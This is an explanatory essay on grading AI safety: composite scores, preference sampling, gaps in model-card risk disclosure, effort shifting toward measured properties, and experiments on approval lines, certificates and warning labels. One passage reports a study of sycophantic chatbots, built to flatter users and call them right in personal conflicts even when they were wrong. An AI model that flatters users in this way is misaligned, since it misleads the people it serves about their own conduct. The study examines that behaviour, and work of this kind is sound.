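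Small changes can also move a company across a grade boundary. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, from December 2025, OpenAI scored 2.31 and earned a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and received a C (though it is still listed as a C+ in one passage of the full report). If all seven experts graded a domain, one of them raising OpenAI's grade there by a full letter would add 1/42, or 0.024, to its overall score, which is roughly what it was missing. Between the two editions, two experts also left the panel, another joined, and the institute added two indicators. The change of letter is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

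The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies claim, so a low grade may mean poor practice or just poor disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share serious concerns about advanced AI, and a panel with other views might have graded existential safety less severely.

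Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. That is a fair point for a buyer who plans to add them, but it doesn't explain all of Mistral's grades. The company has published no safety framework, though it could have written one and still released open models.

### The case for one grade

The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it publishes the index to counter this. It wants visible, comparable grades to put pressure on companies' reputations and help the public tell real safety measures from empty promises. These are good reasons to grade companies on the same scale, but weaker reasons to combine six grades into one, because the domain grades are already comparable. The overall grade mainly makes the results faster to read and report. A reader can take in nine letters at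 a glance, and a journalist can put "C+" near the top of a story, as Axios did.

It is hard to tell whether the pressure works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half of them had answered it, after little interest at first. But the number of respondents didn't rise between the December edition, when five of eight companies answered, and the July one, when five of nine did. Meta joined the respondents and xAI dropped out. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower in July and only Meta improved. The scores might have fallen further without the index, but there is no sign yet of a general improvement.

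Steinle gives a different argument for composite scores, which also applies to private decisions. When people compare systems one property at a time, they can always claim that their favourite's strengths outweigh its weaknesses, and they struggle to reason about trade-offs among more than three or four conflicting properties. With a formula, they at least have to state what they are trading. This is an advantage if they write the weights down beforehand. The index loses part of this advantage because the experts choose the weights within each domain and those weights aren't published.

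Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that no single ranking can suit all users, because users want different things from a model. The two propose that public rankings report the separate results and let users set their own weights. They also want users to be able to filter out models that miss a requirement, which amounts to setting a floor.

A single grade is useful for putting public pressure on companies even if its weights are debatable, because a company can't easily dismiss a D by pointing out that another formula would have given it a C-. But the weights can change which system ranks first, so someone choosing a system to buy should use the separate scores.

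### Preference sampling

Many people choosing a system can't say how much weight they give each score. Steinle addresses this with preference sampling. A computer draws a random set of weights, works out every system's weighted average and records the winner. It repeats this thousands of times, and a system's final score is its share of the wins.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random positive numbers that add up to one. The user chooses one setting per dimension. Settings of 1, 1 and 1 make every weighting equally likely. Settings of 5, 3 and 3 favour the first dimension, giving it 45% of the weight on average. Settings of 50, 30 and 30 keep the same averages but produce random weights much closer to those averages, which suits a user who is surer of the weights.

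When weightings are drawn at random, with each equally likely, A wins about 55% of the draws among the housing office's four candidates, C 30% and B 14%. D never wins, because B always beats it. The plain average doesn't show that A's first place depends on the weights, and that another candidate wins in nearly half of the draws.

But B's 14% share greatly understates how well it does, because B comes second in another 69% of the draws and preference sampling doesn't count second places. Steinle recognises that the method may penalise frequent runners-up. The shares also depend on which other systems are compared. If C were removed, B's share would rise from 14% to 41%, even though B hadn't changed.

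Steinle's own results also favour specialists. On the TrustLLM data, GPT-4 won 45% of the draws, four other models won the rest, and the remaining 16 won none. Baidu's Ernie won none despite coming second on the plain average. A version of Open Assistant that had come seventeenth on that average won almost 10% of the draws, largely because of its fairness results. Steinle considers the short list of winners an advantage of the method, but it includes some poor choices for people who want a good all-round system.

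Steinle also found that about half of the models that no other model dominated never won any of 100 million draws, and concludes that such models would never be any user's best choice. That holds only for users who rank models by a weighted average of their scores. For example, system X might score 100 and 0 on two measures, Y 0 and 100, and Z 45 on both. Whatever the weights, either X or Y averages at least 50, so Z can never win. But a user who needs at least 40 on both measures has to pick Z.

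Preference sampling uses a weighted average in every draw, so high scores can still mask a low one. System A wins most of the draws despite scoring 60 on manipulated instructions. The office can avoid this by applying its floors before sampling. With the floor at 75, only B and D are left, and B wins every draw.

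## Safety properties the scorecard does not show

Every rule for combining scores, from averages to floors, uses only the properties in the table. If the housing office's scorecard had no privacy column, it would show two scores for C, 90 for refusals and 89 for manipulated instructions. C would then have the highest equal-weight average and the highest minimum score, clear a floor of 75 on both properties, and dominate B and D. The office would choose C with some confidence and would get the system with the lowest privacy score of the four, 64.

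A real office would not see the missing column afterwards. It can still conclude some things from the column's absence, but what it can conclude depends on why the result is missing.

### Five reasons for a gap

| Why the result is missing | What the chooser should infer |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the property | The system is probably typical of similar ones, with a wide margin of error |
| The developer tested it and kept the result back | The result was probably poor |
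| The result went into a composite score | It lies within limits that the chooser can sometimes calculate |
| No accepted test exists | Nothing that separates the candidates, since all have the same gap |
| The problem came to light after somebody wrote the card | The card is out of date, and later reports matter more |

If nobody has tested how assistant B behaves forty messages into an angry conversation, but similar assistants average 80 on such a test, then 80 is a sensible guess for B. Evaluation Cards, a public website that collects reported test results for thousands of AI models, warns policymakers not to treat a missing result as evidence of safety or as a low score. A guess of 80 is consistent with both warnings, but it doesn't justify approving B when the minimum score is 75. If the scores of similar assistants have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8 points, about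 27% of them would fall below 75.

A result that a developer has withheld is a worse sign than no result, because developers normally publish results they like. But it is hard to know that a withheld result exists. Some providers asked MLCommons to leave their results out of the French edition of AILuminate, so those results exist and the providers didn't want them published. When a provider forbids benchmarking, there may be no result at all, although a ban on testing isn't reassuring.

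Someone who sees only a system's average score can still work out how low any one of the individual scores could be. If three equally weighted scores average 84 and none can exceed 100, the lowest possible score is 3 × 84 − 200, or 52. With six scores, the same average allows one as low as 4, so it gives almost no assurance about any single score.

There is no accepted test for some properties, such as how a year of talking to a machine will affect tenants' trust in the housing office. Such a gap can't help the office choose between A and B, but it may be a reason not to use either for certain tasks.

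Cards also go out of date. A card written before the 2023 study of abuse images in training data could not have mentioned its findings, and a reader would have learned of them only from a revised card or the news. An empty field looks the same whatever the reason for it, so it helps to know which reason is most common.

### How much model cards leave out

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues searched every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, then checked what those sections contained.

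| Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share of all repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | 765,973 | 100% |
| With a model card | 461,181 | 60% |
| With a section on risks | 64,116 | 8.4% |
| With real information in that section | 9,668 | 1.3% |
| With distinct risk text, counting each version once | 2,672 | 0.3% |

Only 14% of the cards had a risk section, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of another card's. Most of the duplicates were unfilled templates, with 52,983 cards still showing the default text that asks the developer for details of the risks. Copying was also common among the 9,668 cards whose risk sections had been filled in, which contained only 2,672 distinct versions.

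Many models on the site are adapted from a well-known one, and Rao and colleagues suspect that their developers reuse the original model's risk section. Copying it isn't always careless, since the original's weaknesses probably largely carry over. But someone choosing a model also needs to know what the adaptation changed, which the copied text can't include.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, found a similar figure with a different method. They took 456,545 projects that were ready to use in June 2024, scanned the cards with a tool built by Hugging Face staff, and removed placeholder text. Developers had documented some evaluation in 15.9% of the projects and risks in 2.2%. The two studies counted different sets of models, but in both, one or two models in a hundred had useful risk information.

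These averages overstate the problem for a typical buyer. Individuals contributed about 88% of the projects in the second study, and only about 5% of the projects had been built into an application on the site. A buyer such as a city is unlikely to consider small personal projects. Popular models also have better cards. In Liang and colleagues' 2022 data, 39% of the 100 most downloaded models had a section on risks and limitations, compared with 17% of all cards, but most of those 100 still had no such section.

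Between October 2022 and July 2024, the number of model cards rose about fourteenfold, but the share with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%. The distinct risk sections also became shorter, from an average of 883 characters to 760.

People choosing a model cannot count on fuller disclosure in the fields where mistakes are most dangerous. In an analysis of 7,092 models with published training data and other details, Chakraborti and colleagues found no significant difference in risk reporting between models for medicine, law or finance and other models. But models with an evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of also having their risks documented, after allowing for size, popularity and the kind of developer.

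Many of these omissions probably come from lack of effort. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which people said the risk section of a model card took the longest and was the hardest to complete. When one volunteer built the model, an empty section most likely means that nobody did the work, and people choosing a model should treat the property as untested.

### Listed risks and recorded harms

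A completed risk section can still leave out important risks. Rao and colleagues sorted 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards into seven categories, and did the same with the 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms, as of January 2025.

| Category | Share of risks that developers list | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
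| Failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The gap between incidents and model card warnings is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning Rao and colleagues quote from a model card is that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which leaves readers to infer the risk of fraud.

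The comparison has weaknesses. The database draws on news reports, so it is more likely to include sudden, newsworthy harms than slow ones. GPT-4o sorted the risks and incidents, and it agreed with human judges on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. The incidents also involve many products whose models were never on Hugging Face. These weaknesses seem unlikely to fully explain a gap as wide as 4% versus 22%, but they could easily account for part of the smaller differences.

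A harm's share of incidents also doesn't measure the risk it poses to a particular chooser. The housing office won't suffer much if a stranger uses the same model to fake a video. It has more reason to worry about privacy, where most recorded incidents were leaks of sensitive information and few were attacks on a system's security. Developers mentioned privacy and security in only 3% of their warnings, so a long risk section that mentions neither should not reassure the office.

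Vague wording adds to the problem. Some developers report precise limits, such as poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Others write that a model "makes mistakes", which doesn't help anyone choose because it is true of every candidate.

### What a hidden property costs

A system with excellent published scores may also do well on safety properties nobody published. How likely this is depends on the correlation between the published and unpublished properties, usually written *r*. It runs from 1, when the two rise together perfectly, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one always falls as the other rises.

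Suppose ten assistants have a published score and a hidden property, and both are standardised, meaning rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best prediction of the same system's hidden result is then

*r × 1.54*

The next table also converts this into points, for a hidden test with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.

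| Correlation *r* | Hidden result of the top system, in standard deviations | In points | Chance that it falls below 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 above average | 92.3 | Almost none |
| 0.3 | 0.46 above average | 83.7 | About 13% |
| 0 | Average | 80 | About 27% |
| −0.3 | 0.46 below average | 76.3 | About 43% |

If the office could see the hidden results and chose on them alone, it could expect 92.3. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing the top published score gets it less than a third of the way from the average to 92.3. With no correlation, the office should expect no better result on angry conversations than from a random pick, and with −0.3 it should expect a worse one.

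A longer list of candidates increases these effects. The best of twenty published scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of −0.3, that assistant's hidden result would be 0.56 standard deviations below average, a score of 75.5 points. An office that compared more assistants to find the top published score would therefore end up with one that did worse on the property it couldn't see.

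The office can't calculate *r* from the scorecard, which shows only one of the two results. Someone could estimate it from other systems that have both, but an estimate from a small sample is unreliable. If the correlation across ten systems is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.78, so the office would not know whether a higher published score goes with a better or a worse result on the other measure.

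### How a good score can become a bad sign

Safety properties should be positively correlated if developers differ mainly in how much work they do on safety, because a company with a large, capable team would do well on all of them. The correlation can turn negative when developers move effort from properties the scorecard omits to those it includes.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of why unmeasured work gets neglected. In its model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer can measure some results better than others. The worker weighs pay against how tiring the work is. In the central case, tiredness depends only on total effort, so an hour on an unmeasured task is as tiring as an hour on a measured one but earns nothing. A higher reward for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the rest.

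Holmstrom and Milgrom open with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to the state tests in 1989, which raised their scores without any teaching. They show that when important work is hard to measure, an employer can do best by paying a flat wage that doesn't depend on any score.

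To see what this does to a scorecard, let *T* be a developer's total hours of safety work, and let *D* be the hours on the published property minus the hours on the hidden one. If both results improve steadily with hours, and *T* and *D* are unrelated across developers, then

*r = (variance of T − variance of D) ÷ (variance of T + variance of D)*

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If developers' total hours have a standard deviation of 100 and *D* has a standard deviation of 50, the correlation is 0.6, and the published score is a fairly good guide. If some developers focus on the scorecard while others ignore it, and the standard deviation of *D* rises to 136, the correlation falls to about −0.3. The correlation is negative whenever developers differ more in how they divide their effort than in their total effort.

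If every developer shifted the same number of hours, all the hidden results would get worse, but the correlation would stay the same, so the published score would predict their order as well as before. The argument also assumes that the two kinds of work compete. A better filter might improve both privacy and long conversations, in which case working to raise one score would help with the other.

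Nursing homes in the United States provide a test of whether publishing some quality measures shifts effort away from what is not published. In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing comparable quality measures for nursing homes, first in six pilot states and then across the country. One measure was the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities. Inspectors already checked about 190 aspects of each home, and the new report cards covered only some of them.

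Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes' scores improved on the reported measures and got worse on the unreported ones. She found no evidence that the homes had cut resources for quality, which fits a shift of effort toward the reported measures better than it fits general neglect. Demand also became sensitive to the reported measures, so homes had a commercial reason to improve them.

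A profit motive does not seem to be necessary for this shift. Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compared 1,035 nonprofit nursing homes with 4,244 for-profit ones, using inspections from January to September 2002. Only some states had the report cards by then, so she could separate the effect of publication from national trends. The nonprofits shifted towards the reported measures as much as the for-profit homes did. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported measures.

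Lu warns against concluding that care became worse overall. If the published measures matter most to residents' health, moving effort towards them could be a good use of limited resources. Similarly, an AI developer who neglects a trivial weakness to fix a serious privacy fault has made a better product, though not for someone whose main concern was that weakness.

Families could still find the "unreported" aspects of care in the inspection records, though they were harder to find there. A developer would have even less reason to keep up its effort on an AI property that appears in no record, unless failures in use were likely to become known.

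Lu's results show that average unreported quality fell after publication, but they don't show a negative correlation, in which the homes with the best published scores would have the worst unreported care. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, gives a reason not to assume one. The nursing homes it studied improved several core aspects of care for an inspection, and nearly all of the improvement vanished as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings overstated how good the homes normally were but still predicted which homes were better.

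For AI models, there is evidence about whether risks are documented, which relates to safety only indirectly. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked them from May 2023 to June 2024 on six tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. All else equal, a model that was one standard deviation more accurate had 53% lower odds of having its risks documented. That would lower the group's average chance of 8.7% to about 4%.

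This pattern would appear if competitors spent their time on the ranking and put off writing the risk section. But it is a correlation, and the high-scoring models may have been just as safe. It still gives people choosing a model good reason not to expect the top one on an ability leaderboard to have the fullest account of its limits.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Paul Milgrom, also known for the flat-wage result, and Sanford Grossman each published an argument that sellers will reveal even mediocre results, because buyers will otherwise assume the results are worse.

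In a simple model, each vendor's privacy protection is equally likely to be at any level from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each vendor knows its own level and can publish it at no cost, and none can get away with publishing a false one. Buyers assume that a vendor that publishes nothing has the average level of all the vendors that might publish nothing.

| Round | Levels that might still be silent | Buyers' guess about a silent vendor | Who gains by publishing |
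|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | Level 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Level 2 |
| 4 | 1 only | 1 | Nobody |

Vendors at levels 4 and 5 publish first, because buyers would otherwise take them for a 3. Once they publish, the average level of the silent vendors falls, so a vendor at level 3 now looks better by publishing too. The same then happens at level 2. Only vendors at level 1 stay silent, so buyers should read a blank as a 1.

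This reasoning assumes that every vendor has a test result. Suppose instead that half the vendors at each quality level have never run the test. In a group of 100, the 50 untested vendors average 3. The 50 tested vendors include ten at each level, and the 20 at levels 1 and 2 stay silent. The 70 silent vendors therefore average (50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) ÷ 70, or about 2.6. A vendor at level 2 now gains by staying silent, because buyers can't tell it from the untested vendors.

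| Vendors without a result | Tested vendors who stay silent | Fair guess about a silent vendor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | Level 1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | Levels 1 and 2 | 2.6 |
| 80% | Levels 1 and 2 | 2.9 |

Most small projects on Hugging Face probably belong near the bottom of this table. So few of their developers document any evaluation that readers can infer almost nothing from a missing result, and the advice in Evaluation Cards not to treat it as a low score is sound. A large company with its own testing staff belongs nearer the top. If it publishes results for eleven hazards but not the twelfth, assuming an average score for the twelfth would be too generous.

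Vendors sometimes reveal that they have a result they haven't published. Kuehnert and colleagues found that most vendor forms without performance results still mentioned a measure, and a vendor who can name the measure has quite likely used it. The vendor could still have an innocent reason for leaving out the figure, such as the fear that competitors would see it. A vendor with that fear might decide that a respectable 3 isn't worth publishing.

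Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion from what a seller leaves out, and laboratory evidence suggests that many don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for the early rounds. But receivers' guesses and stated beliefs showed that many were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

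The senders understood this. The amount they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. On the five-point scale, suppose that buyers always read silence as a 2.5. Vendors at level 3 and above publish, and those at 1 and 2 stay silent. The process stops there because no vendor has any reason to change. The silent vendors average 1.5, so buyers overrate them by a full point.

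Most AI buyers lack feedback on their choices. A player in a laboratory experiment can learn over many rounds that undisclosed information tends to be unfavorable, but a city housing office may choose an assistant for tenants only once in several years. It won't find out how the rejected candidates would have done, and the chosen assistant's privacy faults may not come to light for months.

The players in that experiment knew that someone was holding information back, but a person reading a scorecard may not notice that a property is missing. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to this one. Its participants, 115 developers, designers and media professionals, chose between two similar AI models for tasks in the media industry. They used ordinary model cards and also fuller reports, which listed each model's risks by use and ways to reduce them. With the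 fuller reports, participants gave better reasons for their choices and decided more cautiously, which suggests that they had not thought of the missing risks on their own.

People who give better reasons for a choice do not necessarily choose a safer system, and the fuller reports differed from the cards in layout and advice as well as in the risks they covered. To measure the loss from hiding a property, researchers would have to give two groups the same candidates, remove one column for one group, and compare their choices. With the housing office's four systems and a minimum score of 75, a group that saw all three scores should choose B. Unless someone asked about the missing score, a group without the privacy column should choose C, which scores 18 points lower on privacy.

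## Badges, certificates and warning labels

A scorecard that lacks a privacy column still shows its other scores, but a badge shows none. A warning label also leaves out the test results, but it signals a problem instead of approval. In experiments, mostly with imaginary products, some of these marks have changed people's choices a great deal and others hardly at all. The strength of the evidence behind a mark has been a poor predictor of how much it changes choices.

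### How patients respond to a line about approval

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues asked 340 US patients to choose between labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In this discrete choice experiment, each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, picked the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight features, four of which were either present or missing and four of which came in two versions.

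| Feature | What varied | Effect on being trusted (percentage points) | Effect on being accepted for use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Missing or present | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Performance | Low or high | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a health professional | Missing or present | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care | Missing or present | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing | Opt-out or opt-in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
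| Endorsement by experts | Missing or present | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Validation | Internal or external | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety management | Reactive or proactive | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.74 (not significant) |

A line about regulatory approval raised trust slightly more than going from low to high performance did. Going by these averages, patients would trust a low-performing device with that line about as much as a high-performing device without it. That could be reasonable if the regulator had checked things that accuracy figures leave out.

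The result for safety management doesn't show that patients are indifferent to safety, because they never compared a device that had safety checks with one that had none. Some labels mentioned approval and others left it out, but every label described either proactive or reactive auditing of the device. Zhu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "device will be audited" reassured people whichever version they saw. The instructions also told participants that their own health professional had recommended the device.

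The two-version design can't be the whole explanation, because performance also came in two versions and had a large effect. The difference between high and low accuracy was probably obvious to patients, who may have seen the difference between proactive and reactive auditing as a technicality.

In a second experiment, the same people rated four labels one at a time. When a label mentioned approval, the odds of a higher rating doubled for whether it gave them all the information they needed and fell by 37% for whether they wanted a second opinion. An approval line may therefore lead patients to ask fewer questions, which is safe only if the regulator checked what they would have asked about.

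Approval raised trust more among people who were better at reading health information, by 25.1 points for those with high reading health literacy and 13.6 points for those with low literacy. This counts against the idea that badges mainly help people who can't follow the details. However, the participants came from a registry of research volunteers, and 78% of those who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree.

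### Correct and false warnings

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) used an investment game to study fairness and warnings. In each round, participants saw what two machine-learning models had returned to men and to women in the past, then chose one to invest money with. The fair model had paid both genders the same, while the biased model had paid one gender more and had a higher average return. In one pair, the fair model returned 50% to everybody, and the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. Choosing the fair model meant giving up 10 percentage points of average return, so participants had a reason to choose either model.

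The first experiment had 1,326 participants, who each played 48 rounds. Half read the past returns as text and half saw them in a bar chart. Participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time with text and 34.8% with charts. Gaba and colleagues think that written numbers make it easy to subtract one return from another, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Participants' explanations fit this, since those who saw charts were more likely to say they had picked the model that paid their own gender best.

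People's choices also depended on who stood to gain. Among those investing for themselves, only 17.3% of men and 26.1% of women picked the fair model when the bias favoured them, compared with 49.6% and 68.5% when it was against them. Among those investing for a client of unspecified gender, 38.4% of men and 50.0% of women picked it. An official choosing an assistant for tenants is more like someone investing for a client.

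A second experiment, with 410 people, compared eight wordings with four styles of chart. Participants chose the fair model 42.7% of the time with charts and 41.0% with text. Gaba and colleagues argue against comparing these totals with the earlier ones, because the first experiment covered a wide range of returns and the second only two levels of bias. That is a good reason for the totals to differ, but it also means that the 15-point advantage of text does not hold for every pair of models.

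The reversal is probably noise, because a gap of 1.8 points between groups of about 205 people could easily arise by chance. The test that found it statistically significant treated thousands of resampled percentages as separate data points. The amount of bias made far more difference. The share of participants who chose the fair model was 58.0% when the biased model paid one gender 85% and the other 35%, and 25.7% when it paid 65% and 55%.

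The third experiment added the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" to the bar chart. Its 209 participants saw some charts with no warning, some with the warning above the biased model, and some with the warning wrongly placed above the fair one.

| Chart | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| No warning | 38.0% |
| Correct warning, on the biased model | 54.2% |
| False warning, on the fair model | 25.4% |

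The correct warning raised the fair model's share by 16.2 points, and the false one lowered it by 12.6. Participants gave the false warning nearly as much weight as the correct one, even though the bars below it showed equal returns for men and women. Some may have assumed that whoever wrote the warning knew something that wasn't in the chart. That can be a sensible guess about a real product, but anyone who has both a warning and the data should check one against the other.

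Participants received the same pay whatever they chose, so choosing the fair model cost them nothing. Fewer might have given up the higher return if their own money had been at stake.

### Certificates and mathematical proofs

Certificates have had much weaker effects for financial advice than the approval line had for the heart monitor. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. Most were offered a robo-adviser, a program that invests on its own, and the rest were offered a human.

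One group was told nothing about the program's quality. Another read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, had certified it. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the program worked correctly. This kind of proof, called formal verification, shows that a program has a stated property for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only a sample. For example, a proof could show that the program never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants low risk. The proof was therefore stronger evidence about results than the certificate, which concerned standards and working processes.

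| Robo-adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

None of the differences in trust or in the amount invested was statistically significant. The median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified program, but the difference was also not significant in a rank-based test, which suits such uneven data better.

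A small effect remains possible. The averages for the verified program and the one with no information differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take roughly 800 people in each group, and Tausch and colleagues had about 130. Their wording may also have weakened the certificate, because it added that certification did not ensure that the program worked correctly, a disclaimer that a real seller would have little reason to print next to a seal.

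The proof did make people more confident that they understood how the adviser worked, raising the average from 2.95 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. News of the results had a much larger effect, even though one good or bad run is much weaker evidence about a program than a proof is. At the end, half the participants learned that the adviser had made 10% a year and half that it had lost 3%. Trust then differed by 1.25 standard deviations between the two groups, although the message also mentioned market conditions.

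Experiments on AI certification labels more generally have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which a label raised trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which it did not. Labels may help only systems of doubtful quality and add nothing when a system already seems trustworthy enough. This would not explain the robo-adviser results well, because trust without a seal was only in the middle of the scale.

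Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people about labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels, with coloured grades for properties such as accuracy and power use. Most interviewees had some technical experience with AI, but the labels still confused them. One took "robustness", which meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs, as a sign that a model rarely makes things up. Many wanted an official or independent body to issue the labels but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that an issuer might not be objective, and one mentioned possible bribery.

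### Trust, intention and choice

A mark can change what people think of a system without changing whether they use it or how it affects them. In the heart monitor experiment, approval had the largest effect on which device patients trusted but only the fourth largest on which they would accept for use. Oversight by a health professional had the largest effect on acceptance. In the robo-adviser experiment, trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. Gaba and colleagues measured trust by which model people chose, but someone could choose the biased model for its returns without trusting it to be fair.

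Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured opinions and influence separately in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a study of chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable.

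One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw that notice with an added warning, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw all of this plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, but neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been in the conflict or whether they meant to make amends. Each warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw a warning would rate the chatbot as less objective than a random person who saw no banner only about 53% of the time.

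The warnings may have slightly reduced the chatbot's influence, but the study rules out a large effect. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed perceptions of the chatbot but not its influence, which is a stronger claim than their data support. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations with one warning and 0.09 with the other, nearly as much as perceived objectivity fell. The confidence intervals extend to falls of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the team had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

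People who saw a warning said they were less likely to use the chatbot again, by 0.15 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.11 with the longer one. A warning might steer a few people towards another product even if it does little for those who keep using the chatbot.

The words that describe a system may matter even less. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. People who read "trustworthy" rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, but their general trust and intention to use it did not differ. Dorsch and Deroy tested 13 measures and had not predicted either of the two significant results, so both could be due to chance.

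None of these experiments involved people choosing a real AI system to buy or adopt. The closest evidence on real purchases comes from online shops. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, cites research on price-comparison sites which found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. He also points out that firms can test a seal's effect on sales by showing it to only some visitors, and that hundreds of firms renewed their seals year after year. That suggests that seals attracted business, but it doesn't show that the sites displaying them were more trustworthy.

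### What a badge is worth

How much a chooser should rely on a badge depends on which systems get it:

*Chance that a badged system is acceptable = acceptable systems with the badge ÷ all systems with the badge*

Suppose 60 of the 100 assistants on the market are acceptable for the housing office. All 100 vendors apply for a badge, and the issuer gives it to 90% of the acceptable assistants and 40% of the rest. The badge then goes to 54 acceptable assistants and 16 unacceptable ones, so a badged assistant has a 77% chance of being acceptable, compared with 60% for an assistant picked at random. Of the 30 without a badge, six are acceptable.

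In practice, vendors decide whether to apply. A well-known company with a good product may see no need for a badge, while a vendor with a doubtful product has more reason to want one. If all the vendors with unacceptable assistants apply but only half of those with acceptable ones do, the badge goes to 27 acceptable assistants and the same 16 unacceptable ones. The probability that an assistant with the badge is acceptable drops to 27 ÷ 43, or 63%, although the issuer's test hasn't changed.

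| Who applies, and how strict the test is | Chance that a badged system is acceptable | Chance that an unbadged system is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody applies; 40% of unacceptable systems pass | 77% | 20% |
| Half of the acceptable vendors and all the others apply; 40% of unacceptable systems pass | 63% | 58% |
| 30% of the acceptable vendors and all the others apply; 40% of unacceptable systems pass | 50% | 65% |
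| Half of the acceptable vendors and all the others apply; 10% of unacceptable systems pass | 87% | 48% |

In the second row, the badge hardly helps, because an assistant without it is almost as likely to be acceptable. In the third, an assistant with the badge is less likely to be acceptable than one without it. Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that a badge counts in a firm's favour only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. With the pass rates in the first three rows, and every unacceptable vendor applying, more than 44% of the acceptable vendors must apply to meet that condition.

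In the last row, only 10% of unacceptable systems can pass the stricter test, which makes the badge worth having even though half of the acceptable vendors don't seek it.

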